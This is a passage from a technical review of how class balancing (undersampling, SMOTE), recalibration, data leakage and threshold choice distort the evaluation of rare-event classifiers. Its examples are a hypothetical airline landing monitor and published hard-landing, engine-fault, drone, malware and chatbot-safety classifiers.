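The yeast set has only 34 positives, so its figures need some care. Undersampling left about 50 training cases, and Liu attributes the error of 0.395 mainly to this shortage. The evidence is a control model trained on a random subsample of the same size, which had an error of 0.397. But that subsample was also balanced, so the control doesn't show whether the error came from the small training set or the changed prevalence. The change in prevalence alone could account for the error. A model that had learned nothing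 from a balanced set would give every case a probability of 50%, and since 1.4% of the cases are positive, its error would be 0.486.

The low calibration error on the original yeast data is weak evidence that the model can detect positives. Positives are so rare that a model giving every case a probability of zero would have an error of only 0.014.

SMOTE did little harm even though it also made the classes equal in size. One likely reason is that flexible tree models can isolate the small regions that contain synthetic positives and still predict low probabilities elsewhere. Logistic regression cannot do this, and SMOTE shifted its probabilities about as much as undersampling did.

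The prevalence formula cannot undo SMOTE's effect on calibration. When applied to gradient boosting after SMOTE, it raised the average calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, and it more than doubled the error on the income data. Liu offers the plausible hypothesis that interpolation changes the distribution of the positives themselves, so L is no longer the same as in service.

*Recalibration* does not depend on that assumption. The builder sets aside real cases at their natural prevalence, compares the model's outputs with what happened, and fits a curve that converts outputs into probabilities. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses any curve that never falls. In Liu's experiment, Platt scaling reduced the average error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025.

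After Platt scaling, the SMOTE model's AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.848, which erased its gain in ranking over the model trained on the original data (0.850). Liu reports a loss of 0.002 because the comparison is with that model rather than with SMOTE alone. Part of the loss came from holding back 30% of the training cases to fit the curve. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, which might have improved as much, or the undersampled models, whose probabilities were the worst.

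Carriero and colleagues were less successful with recalibration because they changed only the intercept, which multiplies all the odds by the same factor. This can correct probabilities that are all too high, but not the pattern that oversampling often produced, where high probabilities were too high and low ones too low. Platt scaling can correct both errors, but it needs enough positives to fit two parameters. In Liu's yeast data, it had about eight positives in each run.

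A safety monitor can work with distorted probabilities if it only ranks cases and its threshold is chosen afterwards on data with the natural event rate. Distorted probabilities do harm when somebody reads them as risks, because a crew that sees "90%" on a display will react differently from one that sees "0.9%".

### Why the SMOTE literature looks so favourable

Tens of thousands of publications cite SMOTE, and most papers that propose a variant report that it works. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined how 71 empirical studies had tested such methods. Of the 69 that proposed a method, 68 concluded that their own was the best. Only three studies compared the new method with moving the threshold, and only one compared it with plain class weights. None of the 71 reported a measure of calibration.

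The choice of score explains part of this enthusiasm. The most common score, used in 41 of the 71 studies, was the *G-mean*, the square root of the product of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal spread, the G-mean is highest at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, and training on a balanced set moves the model to that threshold. There, the landing monitor makes 89 catches and raises roughly 10,700 false alarms, but its G-mean is still high, at 0.89.

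Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no balancing on 106 data sets with six learners. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the 636 pairings of data set and learner by G-mean, 61.8% by F1, 49.7% by AUC and 34.3% by AUPRC. It worsened the Brier score in 74% of the pairings. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold on the original training data beat SMOTE even by G-mean.

The strongest published support for SMOTE is a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, who tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets and had no variant of his own to promote. Averaged over those data sets, plain SMOTE improved ranking, raising the AUC of support vector machines from 0.857 to 0.900 and of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. These gains fit the pattern in Elor and Averbuch-Elor's results, because the benchmark included no boosted trees or random forests.

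### A text-safety model at two prevalences

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared balanced and unbalanced training data for a language model that screens users' requests to a chatbot. They further trained Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, on prompts from Taiwan. One version was trained on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.2% were unsafe, and another on 2,336 prompts, half of them unsafe. By these figures, each set had about 1,168 unsafe prompts, so the balanced set had nearly 14,000 fewer safe ones.

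| | Trained with 7.2% unsafe | Trained with 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.962 |
| AUPRC | 0.970 | 0.950 |

The test set held 133 unsafe prompts and 532 safe ones. The balanced version caught 128 unsafe prompts with five false alarms, and the other caught 125 with one. These differences are in the direction expected from the mathematics, but they are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. The exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.3% to 2.2% for the balanced version and near zero to 1.0% for the other.

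Chu and colleagues attribute the result to matching the natural class mix. But the larger set also contained far more examples of safe text, and that alone could teach a model to raise fewer false alarms. A fairer test would use two training sets of equal size, or compare both versions at thresholds that give them the same false-alarm rate.

The 7.2% figure may also be well above the prevalence in service. Chu and colleagues chose it to resemble an earlier collection of chatbot conversations, and nearly half of their unsafe prompts were synthetic. Their main source of real chatbot requests held 21,012 distinct prompts. Automated filters selected 930 of these for human review, and the reviewers judged 48 to be unsafe, about 0.2% of the total, though the filters may have missed others. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the measured rates imply a precision of about 50% for the version trained with 7.2%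 unsafe prompts and 17% for the balanced one. If the false-alarm rates hold up on a larger test, the gap in precision would grow from the published three percentage points to 33.

### From patient records to streams of safety events

The lowest prevalence in the clinical and simulated comparisons was 1%, ten times that of the landing example. The prevalence correction works equally well at 0.1%, but balancing the training data requires more drastic changes. Undersampling would discard 99.8% of the airline's data, and SMOTE would have to make 998 synthetic examples of the rare class for each real one. The usual benchmarks provide little evidence about prevalence this low, as many are small. Of the data sets in Intharah and colleagues' survey whose size the original papers report, half have 800 cases or fewer.

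Safety monitors also tend to process continuous recordings, in which neighbouring windows are nearly alike. The closest match to one window of a dangerous approach will often be another window from the same approach, so SMOTE would mostly interpolate between moments of a single event and add little variety. When it interpolates between different flights, it may produce combinations of speed, thrust and flap settings that do not occur in flight. Andersen and colleagues raise the same concern about impossible combinations of laboratory values. Developers of flight-data classifiers still use SMOTE, and some developers in other fields apply it before splitting the data, which creates a separate problem.

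Of the data sets in these comparisons, the intensive-care blood sugar readings are most like safety-monitoring data, with millions of measurements, repeated readings from each patient and few positives. They also produced the clearest disagreement between scores, with undersampling doing better on AUC but worse on AUPRC. An airline could resolve that disagreement for its own monitor by training one version with undersampling and one without. It would choose each version's threshold on validation flights with the natural rate of dangerous approaches, so that both stay within the same limit on false alarms. It could then count how many dangerous approaches each version catches on flights that weren't used to train the versions or choose their thresholds.

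## Experiments on splitting the data

An airline that sets flights aside for testing can still get a score that is too high, even if nobody knowingly trained the model on those flights. Information about them can reach the model through synthetic data, other pieces of the same recording, later flights, or the builder's own choices. This is called leakage, and the worst forms can make a model with no skill look nearly perfect.

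*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, sorts leakage into three types. Builders may fail to keep the training and test sets apart, give the model measurements it could not legitimately have, or test on cases unlike those the claim is about. A landing monitor would have the second problem if its data included an inspection code that mechanics enter only after a hard landing.

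At its May 2024 update, the list held 41 reviews from 30 fields, which together had found errors affecting 648 papers. Reviewers tend to look where they suspect trouble, so this total does not show how common errors are overall. Some reviews found errors in most of the papers they examined, including 22 of 30 in computer security and 156 of 171 in law. Kapoor and Narayanan's own review covered the prediction of civil war, which is also a rare event. They found errors in four of 12 papers, and all four had claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

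### Oversampling before the split

Suppose the airline uses SMOTE to turn its 100 dangerous approaches into 99,900, and then moves a random fifth of all the data into a test set. The test set holds about 19,980 dangerous approaches, of which only about 20 are real. SMOTE makes each synthetic approach from two real ones, and each of those has a one-in-five chance of being in the test set. About 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the synthetic approaches in the training set are therefore made from at least one real approach in the test set.

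Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed how much applying SMOTE before splitting the data can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 points with five random measurements each and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. The AUC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, compared with 0.48 when they applied it only to the training set and 0.49 without it. Guessing would give about 0.5.

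The main subject was preterm birth, meaning birth before 37 weeks. A public database released in 2008 holds 300 half-hour recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus, each from a different pregnancy. Of these pregnancies, 262 ended at term and 38 early. Doctors still find preterm birth hard to predict, yet many published models seemed to predict it almost perfectly from these recordings.

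Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies of the database. Eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. Another eight had evaluated their models on a subsample, which avoids the imbalance a clinic would face and makes the results less certain. Two had cut the recordings into segments, so segments of one recording may have ended up in both the training and test sets. The remaining three studies appeared sound to the reviewers.

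They then rebuilt the eleven suspect studies, filling in missing details as favourably as they could. The table shows the six that reported an AUC that wasn't limited to early recordings. ADASYN is related to SMOTE.

| Learner and oversampling method | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
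| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

With oversampling done in the correct order, the AUC across all eleven ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. A random ranking of 38 positives and 262 negatives would usually score between 0.40 and 0.60, and nine of the eleven fall in that range. The evidence that the original studies used the faulty order is indirect. It consists of their descriptions and the fact that only the faulty order produced scores close to theirs. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for gaps this large.

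The three methodologically sound studies had modest results. One reached an accuracy of 89% on a subset where always predicting "term" would score 86%. Another had a recall of 68% with a false-alarm rate of 29%, and the third raised AUC from 0.57 to 0.60 by adding a new measurement. One reviewer of the 2020 paper called the errors it describes quite obvious. Vandewiele and colleagues agreed but replied that high-profile journals had published many studies containing them.

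Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, ran a similar comparison on 7,043 telephone customers, 27% of whom had cancelled their contracts. Averaged over ten kinds of model, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.84 when SMOTE came before the split. About 36% of the synthetic training cases derived from test cases, as the calculation for the airline predicts. Class weights create no new cases, so applying them in the same faulty order left F1 at 0.57.

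Some of that rise comes from higher prevalence rather than memorised test cases, because SMOTE also balanced the test set and F1 increases with prevalence. Roy's averages imply a recall of about 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 17% for the correct procedure, and on a balanced set those rates give an F1 of 0.68. So roughly 10 of the 26 points come from the higher prevalence, and the rest come from synthetic cases that resemble each other across the split. For logistic regression, which has little capacity to memorise single cases, the higher prevalence accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.63 to 0.78.

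Resampling the data before splitting it is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues read the full text of 110 papers that applied SMOTE. In 46 of them the researchers resampled the whole data set before splitting it, in 41 they resampled only the training data, and in 23 the order was unclear. After weighting for how they drew the sample, Intharah and colleagues estimated that researchers resampled first in 37% of papers (95% interval 26% to 48%), and they saw no trend over time. They also searched the medical literature for studies that compared the two orders, and found that resampling first inflated the scores in all eight such studies.

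### Pieces of one event on both sides

Suppose the airline again cuts each approach into 30 overlapping windows and puts a random fifth of all windows in the test set. A typical test window then has about 23 windows from the same approach in the training set. Because these windows are so alike, a flexible model can learn to recognise the approach and remember how it ended, which doesn't help on a new flight. The performance estimate is therefore too high, and widening its confidence interval to allow for correlated windows doesn't correct that.

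Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, collect examples from studies that classify brain recordings. Researchers in this field often split the data by segment rather than by person, so segments from the same person can end up in both the training and test sets. According to a survey the paper cites, most of the clinically oriented studies that used deep neural networks split their data this way. The Princeton University list includes similar overlaps in 17 of 17 papers on satellite imaging and 42 of 59 in one review of molecular biology.

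There is less evidence on how much this inflates a score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports the largest set of controlled experiments on leakage, covering 2,047 public data sets with two classes each. For each data set, Roth compared the AUC of a correct procedure with the AUC of the same procedure with one deliberate fault. Both procedures used *cross-validation*, in which a builder divides the data into parts (here five) and, for each part, trains a model on the others and tests it on that part.

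One of the faults was training on exact copies of test cases, an extreme version of overlapping windows. With 10% of the cases duplicated, AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.026 in models that memorise easily. The effect was strongest for single decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case from the most similar training cases. It was much weaker for logistic regression.

Roth could test a true grouped split on only one data set, a record of clicks on advertisements, because most public data sets have lost the identity columns that such a test requires. Splitting at random gave an AUC 0.01 higher than keeping all the records for each advertisement on the same side of the split. This result is weak evidence about flights or patients, where the pieces of a recording have far more in common.

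What counts as a group depends on what the builder wants to claim, as Apicella and colleagues point out for patients. If an airline will use a monitor on its own fleet, it can train the monitor on earlier flights of the same aircraft, and it only has to avoid dividing a single flight between the training and test sets. If it wants to sell the monitor to other airlines, it should hold out entire fleets for testing, much as hospitals test a model on patients from elsewhere.

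### Training on the future

A random split also lets a model train on cases more recent than the ones it has to classify, which is impossible in service. Training on later cases does no harm if the cases never change, but runways close, airlines buy new aircraft and attackers invent new methods.

Security researchers took this up early because malicious software changes quickly. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked whether the detection of malicious Android apps was a solved problem, given published F1 scores of up to 0.99. They argued that two faults had inflated such scores. *Temporal bias* arises when a classifier is trained on apps newer than the test apps, and *spatial bias* when the share of malicious apps is unrealistic. They proposed rules for time order and class shares and applied them to three published classifiers and 129,000 apps spanning three years.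 In the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), even regularly retrained classifiers did not always perform consistently over time, so retraining does not remove the need for such tests.

Even an evaluation that follows both rules doesn't settle how good a classifier is, because the score can depend on the data set. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) ran five classifiers on two data sets that follow both rules and cover the same years, 2014 to 2018. All five had consistently higher F1 scores on one data set than on the other.

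In one of the two sets, an app counted as malicious if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while in the other, four were enough. Chow and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule may select malware that is easier to detect, which would be another case of spectrum bias.

The makers also dated the apps differently, one by when the code was last modified and the other by when somebody first submitted the app to a scanning service. Old malware often resurfaces years after its creation. Chow and colleagues redrew one data set by creation date, using the apps on record in 2025 rather than only those on record in 2019. In the new version, more of the malware in the later test years belonged to families already in the training data. They recommend using the date on which an app entered the market, because that is when a detector would have encountered it. By their count, 95% of the Android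 data sets they surveyed break at least three of their recommendations. The recommendations are new, so this figure shows how easily researchers overlook such choices but does not prove that the published results are wrong.

For other kinds of data, Roth compared random splits with *walk-forward* tests, in which each model is trained on the past and tested on the period that follows. The early models have little training data, which lowers their scores even if the data do not change over time. Roth therefore gave the random splits equally small training sets. On 14 data sets with genuine dates, ignoring time order raised AUC by 0.023 on average, though AUC rose in only eight of them. On 92 sets of currency prices, which should hold no exploitable pattern over time, the average difference was −0.006.

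The average of 0.023 is rough. In the most striking example, card fraud, the rise was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions but 0.013 on the full 284,000. An airline therefore can't take a correction from these figures and has to measure the effect on its own flights. It also needs records that cover a long enough period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that data from a single moment cannot show change over time, however they are split.

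### Choosing by the test score

Even a fully separate test set gives inflated scores if the builder uses it to choose the best monitor. Suppose ten monitors all have a true recall of 80%, and the airline tests them all on the same 20 dangerous approaches. If they miss approaches independently of each other, the best of the ten will catch 18.5 on average, for an apparent recall of 93%. With 200 dangerous approaches, the best would have an apparent recall of about 84%. Real monitors tend to miss the same difficult approaches, which reduces the inflation.

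Apicella and colleagues prefer to call this a biased evaluation rather than leakage, because nothing from the test set enters the training itself. Either way, the airline gets a monitor that performs worse than its score.

In Roth's experiments, choosing by the test score was one of the most damaging faults.

| Fault | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the measurements, or similar preparation, on the full data | at most 0.005 |
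| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Ignoring time order (14 data sets with genuine dates) | 0.023 |
| Picking the best of ten model settings by test score | 0.040 |
| Picking the best of ten random seeds by test score | 0.045 |
| Oversampling before the split (data sets cut to 2,000 cases) | 0.069 |

The first row shows that calculating the scaling from the full data had almost no effect on AUC, which is surprising because textbooks prominently warn against it. Scaling puts all measurements on a common range, and calculating that range from the full data lets the test cases influence it. The effect was small because a few extra cases barely change an average.

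For model settings, Roth compared the winner of ten with a setting chosen at random, so part of the rise reflects real differences between settings. About 90% of the rise appeared to be luck at around 1,900 cases, the median size of the data sets, but only about 10% did at 10,000 cases. These estimates assume that random seeds differ by luck alone. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so the assumption is reasonable, though Roth did not test it.

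The size of the seed effect is uncertain. In a second experiment, choosing the best of ten seeds gained 0.016 for random forests, and choosing the best of 100 gained 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing because it gives the same model every time. In the data sets that Roth tested at different sizes, the gain from choosing seeds fell to 0.007 at 5,000 cases. This is little reassurance when the danger is rare, because luck depends mostly on the number of dangerous cases. At the airline's prevalence, 5,000 approaches contain about five dangerous ones.

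Cross-validation also made the results look more certain than they were. A common way to calculate a 95% interval is to take the mean of the five scores plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √5. Only 55% of the intervals Roth checked this way contained the AUC measured on a large part of the data held out from the start. Five scores are too few for the factor of 1.96, and they are not independent, since any two of the five models share most of their training data. Leaving out the division by √5 raised the share of intervals containing that AUC to about 87%.

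These figures come from ordinary tables of data, mostly without rare events, and from faults that Roth introduced deliberately. They may not carry over to images, text or sensor recordings. Roth also worked alone and develops a software package meant to prevent several of these faults. The ranking of the faults is more useful than the exact values, but other researchers have not yet repeated it on data of their own choosing.

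Studies of class balancing still routinely use the test data to choose their method's settings. Intharah and colleagues found that 35 of 71 studies did this, and the share rose from 36% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. One method had 294 configurations to choose from, while SMOTE, which it was compared with, had two.

### Thresholds from the wrong data

One way to tune a threshold on the wrong data is to use a validation set with the wrong prevalence. Suppose the airline balances its validation set and picks the threshold with the highest F1. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, this threshold gives a recall of 91%, a false-alarm rate of 12% and an F1 of 0.89. On the fleet's 100,000 approaches, it produces about 12,300 false alarms.

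Using a natural-prevalence validation set changes the result completely, but F1 may still lead to a threshold the airline doesn't want. F1 is twice the number of dangerous approaches caught, divided by the sum of all alarms and all dangerous approaches. Adding an alarm on an approach that has probability q of being dangerous raises the numerator by 2q on average and the denominator by 1, so it improves F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. The best F1 the landing monitor can reach in service is about 0.25, so at the threshold that achieves it, the monitor raises no alarm on approaches with less than about a 12% chance of ending badly.

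| How the airline picks the threshold | Dangerous approaches caught (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 on a balanced set | 91 | 12,300 |
| Best F1 at natural prevalence | 23 | 60 |
| At most 50 false alarms for one more catch | 52 | 720 |

Only the third row is based on what the airline is willing to accept. The other two use the trade-off built into the formula for F1. The same conflict appears in Roy's real customer data. The threshold with the best F1 caught 68% of the customers who were about to leave. Losing a customer cost the company two years of fees, and a retention offer cost $50. At those prices, the cheapest threshold caught 99% and reduced the total cost for 1,409 customers from about $213,000 to $59,000. Sending the offer to everyone would have cost about $70,000, so most of that saving needs no model. The calculation also assumes that every customer who gets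 an offer stays.

The other mistake is to choose the threshold on the test set. Suppose the builder lowers the threshold until the monitor catches all 20 dangerous approaches in the test set, so that measured recall is 100%. The next dangerous approach is equally likely to rank anywhere among those 20, so it has a one-in-21 chance of scoring below them all and being missed. Expected recall in service is therefore about 95%. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 fits both recall and precision to the test set, because the builder can set it just low enough to include a lucky catch and just high enough to exclude an unlucky false alarm. When a paper reports its best F1 over all thresholds, nobody could have known which threshold would give that score before seeing the test results.

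### Splitting when positives are few

Suppose the airline's 100,000 approaches span four years, with 25 dangerous approaches in each year. The simplest sound design is to train the monitor on the first two years, choose its settings and threshold on the third, and test it on the fourth. If the monitor catches 20 of the 25 dangerous approaches in the fourth year, its recall is 80%, with an exact interval from 59% to 93%.

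A rolling design gets more test data from the same flights. The airline builds a monitor from the first year and tests it on the second, then builds one from the first two years and tests it on the third, and so on. In each round, it chooses the threshold on the latest part of the past data, before looking at the test year. The three test years together contain 75 dangerous approaches, and if the monitors catch 60 of them, the interval narrows to 69% to 88%. The airline should add up catches and false alarms over the years, because an AUC or F1 from a single year with 25 positives is very noisy. It should also show each year's results separately, since a steady decline would suggest that conditions are changing.

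The combined figure evaluates a method of building monitors, not any single monitor. It may slightly understate how well the final version performs, since that version is trained on more data than the earlier ones.

Before splitting the data, the airline removes duplicate records and labels every window with its flight, so that each flight stays whole. For cross-validation within the training years, it assigns entire flights to folds and spreads the dangerous ones evenly, so that every fold contains some. It should also check whether the dangerous approaches cluster in some other way. If 15 of the 25 in the test year happened at one airport during a few weeks of storms, the 25 events provide much less information than 25 unrelated ones would, and the airline should report the results for that airport separately.

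Splitting the data by date must also account for delays in labelling. If investigators take two months to confirm that a landing was dangerous, the labels for November and December landings would not be available to train a monitor built on 1 January. The airline should leave those two months out of the training data, or the test could overstate how well the monitor would have worked in use.

Balancing, scaling and the selection of measurements all come after the split and use only the training part. The validation and test years keep their natural prevalence. With so few positives, it is also better to compare only a handful of settings, because each extra candidate makes it more likely that the best score is due to luck. The airline writes down its rule for choosing the threshold before it evaluates the monitor on the test year, which it does only once. If the result is disappointing and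 the builders change the monitor, that year becomes validation data, and another unbiased test requires data from new flights.

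## Published aviation classifiers and what their scores imply in service

The landing monitor is hypothetical, but researchers have built real classifiers for hard landings, slippery runways, engine faults, drone failures and diverted flights. Readers can calculate a classifier's precision from its recall, its false-alarm rate and the frequency of the event, which is often the hardest of the three to find.

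### Hard landings

A landing counts as hard when it exceeds the manufacturer's limits. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hard Landing*, the limit for almost all commercial aircraft is a load of 2.6 times gravity at touchdown or a descent rate of 600 feet per minute. A crew that expects a problem can *go around*, which means breaking off the approach, climbing and trying again.

*E-Pilots* (2022) presents a neural network intended to help crews make this decision. The paper uses records of 58,177 commercial flights and reports an average recall of 85% and a specificity of 74% at the go-around point, which means a false-alarm rate of 26%. The table shows what these rates imply for 100,000 approaches.

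| Share of hard landings | Hard landings caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42,500 | 13,000 | 77% |
| 10% | 8,500 | 23,400 | 27% |
| 2% | 1,700 | 25,480 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 85 | 25,974 | 0.3% |

It is uncertain which row applies. In *民机重着陆典型案例分析研究*, a review of typical hard-landing cases, Zhang (2025) reports that about a third of civil aviation safety incidents occur in the landing phase and that a fifth of those are hard landings. By these figures, hard landings make up about 7% of incidents, but the formula uses their share of all landings. Zhang adds that statistics on hard landings remain limited.

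With the classifiers in the last two rows, a crew that obeyed every alarm would break off more than a quarter of its approaches, although go-arounds are rare today. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, a stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch about 26% of hard landings. If 2% of landings were hard, about a third of the alarms at that threshold would be real.

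*E-PILOTS*, a progress report by the Computer Vision Center, one of the project's partners, quotes an accuracy of 78% and calls it very promising. It does not give the share of hard landings in the data behind that figure. If 2% of landings were hard, a rule that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate. Cranfield University supplied the project's flight database and planned to demonstrate the system in a simulator. By the time of the report, the pandemic had limited the team to simulator experiments with a few volunteers.

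Other teams report different kinds of scores, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Risk Prediction Model of Hard Landing Based on Random Forest Algorithm* (2021) describes a model trained with SMOTE and tested on real flights. Its recall of 85.5% nearly matches that of E-Pilots, but the abstract gives no false-alarm rate or precision, so the two models could differ greatly in how often they give the crew false alarms. In *A Dual Two-Stage Attention-based Model for interpretable hard landing prediction* (2025), Shang, Li and colleagues tested a neural network on 37,920 flights. They report better precision, recall and F1 than competing models, but their abstract gives no figures.

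*Explainable prediction for hard landing of civil aircraft based on LightGBM-SHAP* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest scores, with an accuracy of 99%, a "correctness" of 92% and a recall of 88%, after processing that included "sample balancing". If correctness means precision, we can use these figures to estimate p, the share of hard landings in the test set. The model misses 0.12p of all cases and raises false alarms on 0.88p × 8/92 = 0.077p. These errors add up to 0.197p, which must equal the 1% error rate, so p is about 5%. Because the accuracy is rounded, p could be from 2.5% to 7.6%.

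The test set was therefore not balanced, since the same precision and recall on a balanced set would give an accuracy of only 90%. The 5% share of hard landings may still not be the natural rate, because some harmless flights could have been dropped. The implied false-alarm rate is about 0.4%. If one landing in 1,000 were hard, precision would be about 18%, or between 12% and 31% allowing for rounding.

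That would still be far better than E-Pilots, but the two models may make their predictions at different points in the landing. The E-Pilots figures are for predictions made while the crew can still go around. Prediction is easier with data from the last seconds before touchdown, but the warning is less useful. Xiao and colleagues also wanted to identify the causes of hard landings, and the late measurements are valuable for that.

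None of these four abstracts gives the share of hard landings in the test set. Also, when a crew goes around, there is no landing to measure, so nobody knows whether it would have been hard. Some of the worst approaches may therefore be missing from both the training and test data.

Researchers predicting go-arounds have faced the same conflict between recall and false alarms. *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) describes false alarms as especially undesirable, yet calls it natural to train on roughly equal numbers of go-arounds and normal approaches. Training on such balanced data produces more false alarms at a fixed threshold.

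The share of landings on slippery runways changes with the weather. *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings* (2021) reports a boosted-tree model with a recall of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. At these rates, precision is 41% when 10% of landings are slippery and 6% when 1% are, and an airport could see both conditions within a year. The study also compared the model with runway inspectors' reports, which correctly identified more of the non-slippery landings but fewer of the slippery ones. A comparison with current practice is more useful to an airport than a score alone because it shows what adopting the model would change.

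### The same detector on rare and balanced data

Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, tested an engine-fault detector on four sets of simulated jet-engine records from NASA, with very few positives. They trained a neural network to reproduce the sensor readings from the first 85% of each engine's life. When an engine begins to wear out, the network reproduces its readings less accurately, and the detector raises an alarm if the error is well above its usual level in training.

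Between 0.8% and 1.3% of the test windows were positive. The last column shows the F1 that the same recall and false-alarm rate would give on a balanced set.

| Data set | Share positive | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | F1 if balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 0.8% | 98% | 3.4% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| FD002 | 1.3% | 80% | 1.8% | 37% | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FD003 | 1.2% | 100% | 3.7% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
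| FD004 | 1.1% | 73% | 1.5% | 34% | 0.46 | 0.83 |

The detector's F1 on FD001 was 0.33, and the same detector would have scored 0.97 on a balanced test set. Its two highest published F1 scores are on FD002 and FD004, which would have the two lowest scores on balanced data. The detector misses more faults on these two data sets, which contain six operating conditions instead of one, but it also raises fewer false alarms.

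Sánchez and colleagues defend the low precision on the grounds that a missed fault could be catastrophic, while a false alarm leads only to an inspection. They intend the alarms to trigger a review by experts rather than an engine shutdown. That is reasonable, but the workload depends on the size of the fleet. The detector checks each engine after every flight, so 200 healthy engines flying once a day would produce about seven false alarms a day at the FD001 rate. Some of these will cluster because the windows overlap. Sánchez and colleagues also suggest waiting for five alarms in a row, which would filter out alarms caused by brief sensor glitches but delay real warnings.

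Sánchez and colleagues count the last 10% of an engine's life as degraded, yet only about 1% of windows are positive, and they do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that NASA's test recordings stop before the engine fails, so few of them reach the final tenth. In that case, the recall of 98% was measured on windows from a small number of engines. If 10% of windows had been positive and the false-positive and false-negative rates had stayed the same, F1 on FD001 would have been 0.86.

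Changing the prevalence can also remove most of the difference between two methods. Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, trained a monitor to recognise when a drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. They cut 1,498 simulated flights into 77,254 windows and used the earliest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 10% for testing. To balance the training data, they relabelled some safe windows as unsafe where the drone was flying erratically, but left the validation and test labels unchanged.

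Averaged over 30 runs, relabelling raised recall from 50% to 81% and lowered precision from 87% to 79%, so F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.80. However, the ratio of safe to unsafe windows was 76 to 1 in the training data and 13 to 1 in the test data. With the same error rates at the training ratio, precision would be about 54% without relabelling and 39% with it. F1 would then be 0.52 without relabelling and 0.53 with it, a gain of about 0.01 instead of 0.17.

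Relabelling still seems to have improved the monitor, because AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97, and moving a threshold can't change AUC. But the F1 gain depends heavily on a class ratio that nobody would expect in service. The program that generated the flights kept moving and resizing obstacles to make them harder to avoid, so even 76 to 1 probably overstates the danger on an ordinary flight.

The same problem affects comparisons between studies. *Generative augmentation of imbalanced flight records for flight diversion prediction* (Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to predict which flights will land somewhere other than their destination. Di Ciccio and colleagues tested a detector on 1,130 flights, 68 of them diverted, and reported a precision of 91%, a recall of 74% and an F1 of 0.82. Dalmau and Gawinowski used 13.6 million flights, 0.2% of them diverted, and reported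 a precision of 82% and a recall of 32%, which gives an F1 of 0.46.

The first detector scored much higher, on a test set in which 6% of flights were diverted, about 30 times the share in the larger study. If 0.2% of flights were diverted, as in that study, its precision would fall to about 24% and its F1 to 0.36, below the second detector's. This estimate is rough because it is based on about five false alarms. The detectors also have different tasks, since the first monitors flights in the air and the second makes predictions before departure.

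### Stricter splits and whole events

In *AeroTSBoost*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested boosted trees on 1,389 recordings of real drone flights in which the drone sometimes lost track of its position, height or motion. They cut the recordings into 218,537 windows of 9.6 seconds, of which 7.2% were positive, and gave the rare class extra weight in training. A new window started every 0.8 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared more than 90% of their readings.

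Wei and colleagues split the data in three ways. The first puts the early part of each flight in the training set and the later parts in the validation and test sets. The second does the same but discards windows near each boundary, so that no reading appears in more than one set. The third keeps whole flights together. They also calculated F1 by event, treating a run of consecutive alarms as one alarm and counting it as correct if it overlaps a real failure.

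| Split | AUC | AUPRC | F1 by window | F1 by event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late parts of each flight | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
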